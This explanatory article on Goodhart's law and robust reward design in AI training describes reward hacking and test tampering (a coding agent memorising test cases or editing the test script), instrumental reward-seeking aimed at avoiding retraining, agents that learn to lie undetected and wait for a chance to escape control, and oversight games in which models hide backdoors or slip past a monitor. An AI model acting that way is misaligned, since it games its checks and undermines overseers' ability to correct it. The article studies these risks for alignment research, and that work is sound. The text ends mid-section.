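# Goodhart's law and robust reward functions: does a better reward prevent over-optimisation as AI systems grow more capable?

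## Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward function is a rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that raises the score. Developers use reward functions because they can often recognise good work without being able to write out how to do it. But the score is rarely a perfect measure of what they want, and a system that gets very good at raising it can end up doing worse at what they want. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics about measures that become targets. One plan for aligning very capable AI systems, or getting them to do what their designers intend, is to make the reward so robust that even these systems cannot exploit it. Some critics argue that no fixed reward stays reliable under strong optimisation, others that the reward never had to be robust, and others that developers should limit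 the optimisation instead of trying to perfect its target.

### How a reward changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns inputs into actions. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the action is a response, and the policy gives every possible response a probability. In each round of training, the policy produces some responses, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The policy never receives a description of the goal. The score only determines which of the policy's attempted behaviours the algorithm strengthens.

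A person could do the grading, but training needs far more scores than people can give. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way round this. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one of the survey's examples the user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers that reply. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the chance of an annotator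 preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so a reward of 3 is meaningless without another reward to compare it with.

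The policy then trains against the reward model in place of the annotators. Liu and colleagues warn that it may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so developers commonly subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − τ × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures, in nats (a unit of information), how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. It is zero if nothing has changed, and the constant τ sets the price of moving.

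For code and mathematics, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which a program assigns by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with a known one. This is in some ways safer than a learned model of human preferences, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such checks are narrow. A lucky guess with invented working earns the same reward as a careful derivation if both reach the correct answer. Developers can also replace human annotators with an AI judge, but the judge's blind spots then carry over into the reward. Whichever grader they use, the policy trains on a proxy reward, and the true reward, meaning the quality the designers want, is not part of the computation.

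### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In an encyclopaedia entry that a central-banking blog reproduced as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalled that central banks adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had until then tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart observed that a reliable pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. Goodhart described this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

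The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities. The concern in AI training is over-optimisation, where training pushes the proxy reward up past the point at which the true reward starts to fall. This is worse than either version of the law implies, because a measure can stop being informative while the thing it measures keeps improving, only more slowly than the measure. Whether a Goodhart effect is merely disappointing or actually harmful depends on the mechanism behind it.

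### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the *regressional* variant, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height would suggest. In the *extremal* variant, strong selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training examples, the model may keep preferring them well past the length at which they help.

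In the *causal* variant, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a person carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent manipulates the proxy for its own ends. For example, people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

The basketball and umbrella examples come from *Robust Delegation*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay also gives a rough order in which the effects tend to appear as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones. Extremal failures may not appear at all under weak optimisation. If the ordering is right, a developer who has fixed the failures visible in a weak system has little evidence about those that would appear in a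 stronger one.

Goodhart later returned to the adversarial case. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data, publishes it, and then applies it to people who can inflate their figures at a cost. Suppose the rule gives a figure a weight of β, and inflating that figure by an amount a costs (c/2)a². Each person then inflates it by β/c, which makes the prediction too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, the error is exactly 1. A statistician who knows c can correct the prediction by subtracting that 1 in advance. So a measure can remain useful even when people manipulate it, but this correction requires knowing how much manipulation costs. A developer doesn't know the equivalent value for a policy that may yet discover an easier way to cheat.

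### The regressional case in numbers

Suppose that each item's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0. The expected quality of an item, given its score, is then

score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Suppose quality and noise both have variance 1. An item that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, noise. If the noise has variance 3 instead, an item with the same score has an expected quality of only 1.

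If we select harder and pick an item that scores 8, its expected quality is 4 with the smaller noise and 2 with the larger. The score overstates quality by more than before, but expected quality has still risen, and under these assumptions harder selection always raises it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that true reward, approximated by a stronger "gold" scorer, rose and then fell during training. They infer that either the noise had a different shape or another mechanism was at work, because regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot produce a fall. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant.

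The shape of the noise matters a good deal. In one case from MIRI's essay, quality is normal with variance 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10, with even odds. An item scoring 9 then almost certainly has a quality of −1, and an item scoring −8 almost certainly has a quality of 2, so the higher score belongs to the worse item. Someone who knows how the noise behaves can correct for it and recover the quality almost perfectly. Thick-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, is harder to deal with. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normal. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with lower quality. This happens because very large errors are then more common than very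 high quality, so a very high score is evidence of a large error.

### Outer and inner alignment

Even a reward with no errors may fail to produce the intended policy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a trained network that itself searches for outputs that do well by some internal objective, which may differ from the objective it was trained on. *Outer alignment* is the problem of matching the training objective to what the developers intend, and *inner alignment* is the problem of matching the network's internal objective to the training objective.

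Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, only the first agent still does what its designers wanted. The reward was correct, and refining it would not have distinguished the agents in mazes where both always reach the door, but more varied mazes would have. A robust reward can therefore solve outer alignment at most. The terms are still in use, although the researcher Alex Turner rejects the division because he thinks it turns one hard problem into two harder ones.

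### Two senses of "robust"

A *strictly robust* reward has no exploitable error on any input, however strong the optimiser. A *sufficiently robust* reward may have many errors, provided that the agent in question cannot find and exploit them. Sufficient robustness depends on the agent as well as the reward, so a reward can lose it when the agent improves, even if the reward itself has not changed.

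A grader might test a sorting program on three lists. That may be enough to separate working programs from broken ones if the policy only ever writes ordinary sorting code, but a policy that can read the test file could store the three answers and pass without sorting. If a policy finds an exploit like this by chance in one response in a billion, and training samples ten million responses, the exploit will appear 0.01 times on average, so training will very probably never reinforce it. A more capable policy that can work out the exploit, and tries it in one response in ten thousand, will use it about a thousand times in a run of the same length.

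Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They caution that their scaling laws may break down once models are capable of them.

Much of the dispute over robust rewards depends on whether "robust" means strictly or sufficiently robust. An argument that every feasible grader must err somewhere counts against strict robustness, but it counts against sufficient robustness only if it also shows that the agent will reach the error. A grader's good record against today's models is evidence that it is sufficient for those models, but hardly bears on whether it is strictly robust. Computer-checked proof probably comes closest to the strict ideal, since a sound checker rejects a bad proof no matter how clever its author. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, and somebody still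 has to translate what they want into that statement.

### Hacking, tampering and seeking

Writers on this subject use several similar terms for different things. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that calculates shipping costs. The grader runs a set of tests and gives a reward if they all pass. The developers want a function that returns the right cost for every order.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in an unintended way. The agent might write a function that recognises the few orders in the tests, returns the expected figures for those, and gets every other order wrong. The function passes without any change to the tests. The term describes only the behaviour, not the motive, so an agent can hack a reward without having any concept of reward. In a well-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting targets for points and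 never finished the race.

*Reward tampering* means changing the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward. In the shipping example, the agent leaves the function broken and edits the test script so that it always reports a pass. Usage varies, and Wang and colleagues treat tampering as closely related to hacking or even synonymous with it, listing it beside test rewriting in a single class of exploits. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. More thorough tests will expose a function that has memorised a few orders, and locking the test files will stop an agent from overwriting them, but neither remedy fixes the other problem.

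*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The term concerns the reason for an action, so a reward-seeking agent may still write an excellent function for calculating shipping costs if it believes that the hidden tests are thorough and that correct code is the surest way to pass them. On that task, it would look the same as an agent that simply wants the costs to be right. The difference would show if the reward-seeker came to believe that the grader checks only the code's layout, because it would then tidy the layout and neglect the arithmetic. The paper also treats reward-seeking as dependent on context, since a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but hardly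 at all in ordinary conversation.

In *intrinsic reward-seeking*, which Højmark and colleagues call "terminal", the agent wants the reward for its own sake. In instrumental reward-seeking, it wants the reward because that serves another aim. For example, an agent might want its shipping function to pass the tests because it expects developers to retrain versions that fail, and retraining would erase that other aim. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both kinds. The two agents write the same code as long as the tests can affect something the instrumental seeker cares about. Once the tests no longer can, the instrumental seeker has no reason to keep satisfying them. The intrinsic seeker still wants to pass, so it has a reason to edit the test script if that is the easiest way.

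## The case for making the reward function robust

If training strengthens whatever scores well, one response is to improve the scoring. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, outlined a plan for this in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The first step, outer alignment, is to develop an objective that captures what people want "well enough to be getting on with". The second, inner alignment, is to build a system that has internalised that objective, or at least one that does no optimisation beyond pursuing it. Christiano presented this as one strategy among several and doubted that a finished solution would divide neatly into these two steps, but he found the first step useful as a simpler problem to start on.

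### How good the reward has to be

Christiano said that the objective would ideally capture exactly what people want, but that the plan can work with less. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner, who rejects the plan, reports Christiano's clarification that the reward has to track value only on the states the agent can reach, and only closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two differ.

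The restriction to reachable states excuses some errors entirely. A warehouse robot's reward might give an absurdly high score to shelves that float in mid-air, and this would do no harm, because the robot cannot make them float. The condition on prediction does more of the work. Write the reward for a plan as

reward = value + error

An agent that picks the plan with the highest expected reward ranks plans by their expected value plus the grader's expected error. If it expects the same error for every plan, it picks the plan it expects to be most valuable. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 7, and the grader is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by 5. An agent that cannot predict the direction of the errors expects a reward of 10 from A and 7 from B, so it chooses A. If it learns that the grader will overrate B, it expects 12 from B and chooses the worse plan, even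 though the grader is no less accurate than before.

Training can make an error predictable, though. If the grader consistently overrates one kind of plan, training will reinforce such plans once the policy produces one, unless somebody corrects the error first.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in reply to Turner, arguing that a grader can fall short of full robustness and still be robust enough that the agent cannot exploit any errors the grader would make. This sufficient robustness is what the plan's defenders usually need, but it gives them no fixed standard to meet. How close a grader must come to full robustness remains a research question. One related question in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* is how similar two specifications of a goal must be before an agent can maximise one without behaving badly by the other.

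### When people cannot judge

The simplest version of step one relies on a person who can tell which of two behaviours is better. Christiano gives writing an infrastructure bill as an example of a task where this fails. An AI system could produce any number of drafts, but a thousand people reading them might still be unable to predict which would be good for the country.

It often helps to score an AI system's actions after seeing their results. Suppose a system writes emails for a user. The user could score each email on reading it, wait for the reply and score the whole exchange, or judge after three years whether the system's choices had helped to build a lasting friendship. A system that has sent a hundred billion emails may be much better than its user at predicting which wording will get a friendly reply, but once the reply arrives, the user can judge it just as well.

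Waiting also gives the system more opportunity to manipulate what the person will eventually see. Christiano describes an extreme case in which an AI system predicts videos of possible futures and people choose the one they like best. A system that optimises for their choice could build a pleasant village in front of the camera and keep the camera from turning towards anything objectionable. The reward would then be wrong even if people accurately judged what they saw.

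### Graders that improve with the agent

Christiano hopes that AI systems can help with the judging. As the systems improve, they help people answer harder questions, and those answers become training data for better systems. This is a form of *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested about the simplest version, in which people chatted with an unreliable language model while working on difficult tasks. With its help, people did substantially better than either they or the model did alone. An unreliable assistant can therefore be useful, but one that makes mistakes is a weaker test of oversight than one that tries to mislead.

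The most basic way to keep a reward model up to date is to retrain it on the policy's new outputs. As training proceeds, the policy starts to write responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Developers can then pause, sample responses from the current policy, ask annotators to compare them, retrain the reward model and resume training. If the policy had begun to pad its answers because the old reward model favoured length, the annotators could now rate the padded answers lower. But retraining removes only the errors that annotators notice, so the other methods try to make the annotators more capable.

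In *amplification*, the overseer is a person with several copies of the current model as assistants. To compare two bills, the person might ask one copy to estimate the costs, another to look for loopholes and a third to find out how similar laws turned out, and then weigh their answers. The developers train a new model on this team's judgements, give the person copies of the new model, and repeat the process. The team should judge better than any one of its members, which would keep the grader ahead of the policy. Later in the process the assistants do almost all the work, so a flaw in an early model may pass to its successors.

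*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar process called *recursive reward modelling*, in which models that have learned to predict people's preferences give feedback to other models, and successively more capable reward models help to train more powerful systems.

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so the judge may only have to settle the points in dispute. Debate is appealing as a source of robust rewards because a more capable debater also faces a more capable opponent. However, a dishonest debater may build an argument so complicated that its opponent cannot find the error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) with working out conditions under which recursive forms of debate remain sound despite such arguments.

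There is now some evidence from training as well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports training a large model on hard mathematics questions against a fixed AI judge. With debate, the model reached a higher peak accuracy than without it, and kept that accuracy through many more training steps. A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but an extra round of debate made up for this. The researchers had to restrict the debaters to limits of up to 150 words, and they think models trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge without some such restriction.

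### How far a weaker overseer can reach

In all of these methods a weaker judge has to supervise a stronger system, at least at some stage. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of success depends on the gap between them. They set up games between a *Guard*, which plays the overseer, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat the oversight. Up to 14 language models played both roles against one another in each game. From the results, the researchers gave every model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

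P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard's chance drops to 9%. The researchers then fitted lines to show how these ratings rose with a model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers.

They used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether extra steps help depends on the game. Suppose the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer in general, but the game favours Guards so much that the overseer as Guard and the target as Houdini are evenly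 matched. Suppose also that both kinds of rating rise by one point for each point of general ability. If the first overseer oversees the target directly, it succeeds 50% of the time. If a model halfway between them in ability is added, each of the two steps has a Guard facing a Houdini rated 400 points lower. Each step then succeeds 91% of the time, and both succeed 83% of the time.

In a game that doesn't favour Guards, the extra step makes oversight less likely to succeed. If models of equal general ability are evenly matched, oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time in one step and only 6% in two. So the plan needs both small steps and a form of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage.

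The four games gave these estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, with whatever number of steps works best:

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | How ratings change with general ability | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Judges improve; debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Stay hidden among villagers while eliminating them | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
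| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a monitor in a simulated AI company | Guards improve; Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate seems by far the best, but a judge would succeed 50% of the time by guessing. In all four games, the estimates are even lower for larger gaps. The result for Backdoor Code is a little less discouraging than it looks in the table. More capable Houdinis did better because they produced a working backdoor more often, but the Guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor from a more capable Houdini than from a less capable one.

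These numbers are rough. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap in the data was 274 points, and a figure for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. Engels and colleagues also prompted the Houdinis to deceive, and no model learned from its wins and losses. The lack of learning matters for robust rewards in particular. An inspector who misses one backdoor in ten still stops the other nine, but a grader with the same miss rate rewards the policy for each miss, and further training can make the misses more common. On the other hand, unlike the Houdinis, a policy in training may not start out trying to deceive its grader.

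### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable rewards seemed to avoid the problem of a judge weaker than the policy it scores. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and a persuasive argument has no effect on a checking program. Chess is the clearest example, and even Turner accepts it. The whole board is visible and the rules define a win, so a simple program can score a game between players far stronger than any person. A developer can reward the policy for winning and let training find the strategy.

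Nobody knows how to write such a program for most of what people want. Turner points out that this is true even of goals that sound simple, such as making diamonds, or duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. A program could perhaps compare the two strawberries, but it would also have to check that the agent had done nothing harmful to produce the second. The infrastructure bill is even harder to evaluate, because people disagree about what a good result would be and the effects take years to appear. Unit tests, which are automatic but narrow, fall somewhere between these cases and chess. Verifiable rewards therefore work best on tasks that were already easy to evaluate, while Christiano is concerned with tasks that people can't evaluate without help.

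### Byrnes on the design of rewards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also argues for working on reward functions because hardly anyone does. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) describes the reward function as a tiny part of an agent's code with a massive influence on what the agent does. For example, a system that earns +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing becomes superhuman at winning, but if a programmer swaps the two signs, it becomes superhuman at losing. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Byrnes finds the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards much more than they study the hypothalamus and brainstem, which mainly determine what is rewarding.

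Byrnes focuses mostly on future agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning, roughly as Byrnes thinks people do, and expects them to be much harder to align than today's language models. Better grading of their behaviour will not be enough. *Reward Function Design* (2025), a companion piece, calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward in the technical literature is of this kind. A behaviourist penalty for lying can punish only the lies that the grader detects, so it is in effect a penalty for getting caught.

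A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. If a lie gains the agent 1 point but loses it 20 when the grader catches it, lying raises the agent's average reward whenever the chance of detection is below 5%. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers that threshold to 0.5%, but a lie that the grader can never catch still earns reward. Byrnes expects an agent to begin with small, deniable breaches of the rules and, because these earn reward, to learn that breaking rules without getting caught is generally good. The agent would then behave well under observation while looking for a chance to escape control.

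Byrnes is right that the reward favours undetected lies, but the rest of the argument is less certain. For the rest to hold, the policy has to try such lies before training can reinforce them, and it then has to generalise broadly from them rather than learn to lie only in a few situations. Byrnes considers eight optimistic counterarguments like these and accepts none of them.

Byrnes suggests instead a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. People seem to have rewards like this. Someone who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased at once, although nothing new has happened. Likewise, most people who see a spider still feel uneasy after closing their eyes, because they believe that it is there. An AI developer might get a similar effect from interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what a network is computing. The reward could then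 penalise an intention to deceive even when the deception would have succeeded. Byrnes has no finished design and says that if none exists, that would be good to know. The interpretability tool would be part of the grader, so it would also have to be robust enough that the agent could not learn to think in ways that the tool misreads.

### What has to be true for the plan to work

The plan's main practical advantage is that designers control the reward far better than they control what a network learns from it. They can read a reward function, test it on examples, change one part and train again. A network's values, if it has any, are spread across billions of parameters that nobody set by hand. Turner grants this point in an imagined dialogue with a defender of outer alignment. The defender adds that researchers have a good deal of theory about rewards, including proofs about which changes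 to a reward leave the best policies unchanged. Turner replies that researchers can understand a quantity well and still be wrong to work on it.

The advantage counts only if the grader stays ahead of the agent throughout training. Turner calls this unrealistic because the grader would have to judge correctly every plan the agent is smart enough to consider. Christiano's weaker condition allows mistakes that the agent cannot predict, but it must also hold at every stage, including those where people can no longer check the grader's work themselves. If an early model that helps with the grading is untrustworthy, the next model learns from a compromised grader.

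Mistakes also have to be recoverable. Christiano argues that a good enough reward would give a good outcome if every decision had low stakes, because developers could retrain the system constantly as it acted. It might behave badly for a while in new circumstances, but the bad behaviour would become training data. That reasoning fails where one decision can do irreversible damage. Christiano imagines a system that works well except that it starts killing everyone once in every quadrillion decisions. Its average score would be excellent, and training would almost certainly never include such a decision.

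A perfect grader would help with that system only if somebody found the exception in time, so the plan also depends on step two. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that he was optimistic about three approaches to inner alignment: verification, which tries to prove that a system stays within certain limits; interpretability; and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the system misbehave and trains it on them.

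## The case that no fixed reward survives strong optimisation

Christiano's plan tolerates errors in the reward as long as the agent cannot predict them. Its critics reply that errors which look harmless at first can determine the outcome once optimisation is strong enough. In one of the fullest statements of this view, *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that no formal objective can capture everything its developers want, that strong optimisation will probably turn the gap into serious harm, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much. Support for this view comes mostly from mathematical results, which vary widely in their assumptions and in how bad an outcome they prove.

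### Rewards that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) consider a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose reward depends on only J of them. The person values more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

Suppose, for example, that an agent divides 100 hours of hospital staff time between treating patients and cleaning wards. The true value of x hours of treatment and y hours of cleaning is

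value = ln x + ln y

With logarithms, each extra hour adds less value than the one before, and value falls without limit as the hours spent on either activity approach zero. The reward counts only the hours of treatment.

| Hours of treatment (proxy reward) | Hours of cleaning | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 7.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 70 | 30 | 7.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

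The agent does some good at first, because the hospital was short of treatment. After 50 hours, every further gain in reward lowers the true value, which can fall without limit.

The general theorem concerns a value function U(s) and a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 that marks which states s of the world are possible. It assumes that, for every number u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Now take any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any u, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, full optimisation of the proxy ends with a value of u or less. It makes no difference which attributes the reward includes or what route the robot takes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality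 of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the reward includes, the total value eventually drops below its starting level.

The theorem assumes that the robot keeps optimising until the proxy reward reaches its maximum or grows without limit. It also applies only to attributes that the reward leaves out entirely, not to those it measures badly.

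One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the agent to change anything the reward leaves out. Every gain in proxy reward is then a real gain, but the hospital agent could not take any hours from cleaning, so it could help only if some staff were idle. It is also hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep updating the reward. With 30 hours of treatment and 70 of cleaning, another hour of treatment adds about 1/30 to the value, while losing an hour of cleaning subtracts only about 1/70, so the overseer rewards treatment. At 50 hours each, the two effects are equal, and the overseer stops the agent. This works only if the overseer acts before the agent has gone far past that point and the agent doesn't waste resources. An agent that would ruin the cleaning for one extra second of treatment could do unlimited damage between two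 updates, so the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. If both remedies work as assumed, combining them leads to the best possible state. But a reward that people keep revising isn't fixed, so this supports retraining graders more than it supports any single reward.

### Rewards that never rank policies wrongly

Perhaps a proxy could leave things out and still never prefer a worse policy to a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined when this is possible. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

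J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, the rewards are unhackable, because a clean kitchen can at most make up for one room that the proxy reward counts. They become hackable if the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic nine times in ten, and the kitchen every time, earns a lower proxy reward of 0.9 but a higher true reward of 1.9.

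Two rewards are unhackable if no change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, this holds over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if one reward gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward increases in a fixed direction as those frequencies change. If two rewards increase in different directions, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because those sets still leave room for such a change.

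A finite set of policies usually allows a useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem on this point by excluding policies whose visit counts lie on a single line. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, and if the true reward ranks one policy higher, a proxy that doesn't rate them equally must either give the same ranking or reverse it.

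Hackability is a weak kind of failure. The two policies may differ by a billionth in true reward, and training may never encounter either. Hackability also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues caution that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their standard clearly too restrictive, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot infer from hackability whether the trained policy will perform well. The theorem therefore counts heavily against strict robustness but hardly bears on sufficient robustness.

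### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers usually hope that a penalty on KL divergence will keep the policy close to behaviour that the grader scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty can do this depends on how common very large errors are.

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows:

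e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Suppose a light-tailed error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and a heavy-tailed one with probability 1/x³. The light-tailed error exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 responses, and the heavy-tailed one once in 1,000. The gap is much larger at 100, which the heavy-tailed error exceeds once in a million responses and the light-tailed one practically never.

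Now suppose that the starting policy has the heavy-tailed error. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A new policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the starting policy, raises the average reward by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million in one response in 100,000 also raises the average reward by about 15, but at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

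Kwa and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. For every target M and ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. Almost all of its responses are unchanged, so the average true value stays almost the same if that value is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is a lack of real improvement rather than a large loss.

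With the light-tailed error from the example, the trick takes about 10 nats to gain about 10, however rare and extreme the responses are, so the penalty can work. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

Independence matters as much as the tails do. Kwa and colleagues describe a case with normal errors that occur only in responses of middling value. Selecting for higher scores then mostly selects those errors, and the true value levels off. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies dependence more systematically. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, strong selection still raises the goal, even when the two are correlated. In a heavy-tailed case where the largest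 errors tend to go with the lowest values, strong selection drives the goal to its minimum. This is worse than in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, where the policy ends up no better than it began.

High accuracy in ordinary cases protects less against over-optimisation than one might expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough estimate for errors with thick tails. If a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

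Kwa and colleagues tested whether real graders have such errors by running two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous set of random texts. They also ran an adversarial search for texts that scored highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would increase a policy's KL divergence by about 13 nats and its average score by less than 0.03 points. So heavy tails probably don't explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though the reward models in those experiments may have been different. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on the true value.

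Kwa and colleagues also prove only that bad policies exist at low KL divergence, not that training will find them. They expect that reward and KL divergence would more often grow together.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, take their model from the economics of employment, where workers neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. An agent's work has N qualities, of which the grader evaluates K, with K < N. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among them, with diminishing returns, and acts as if it gave each quality this weight:

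- evaluated: λr + (1 − λ)w
- not evaluated: (1 − λ)w

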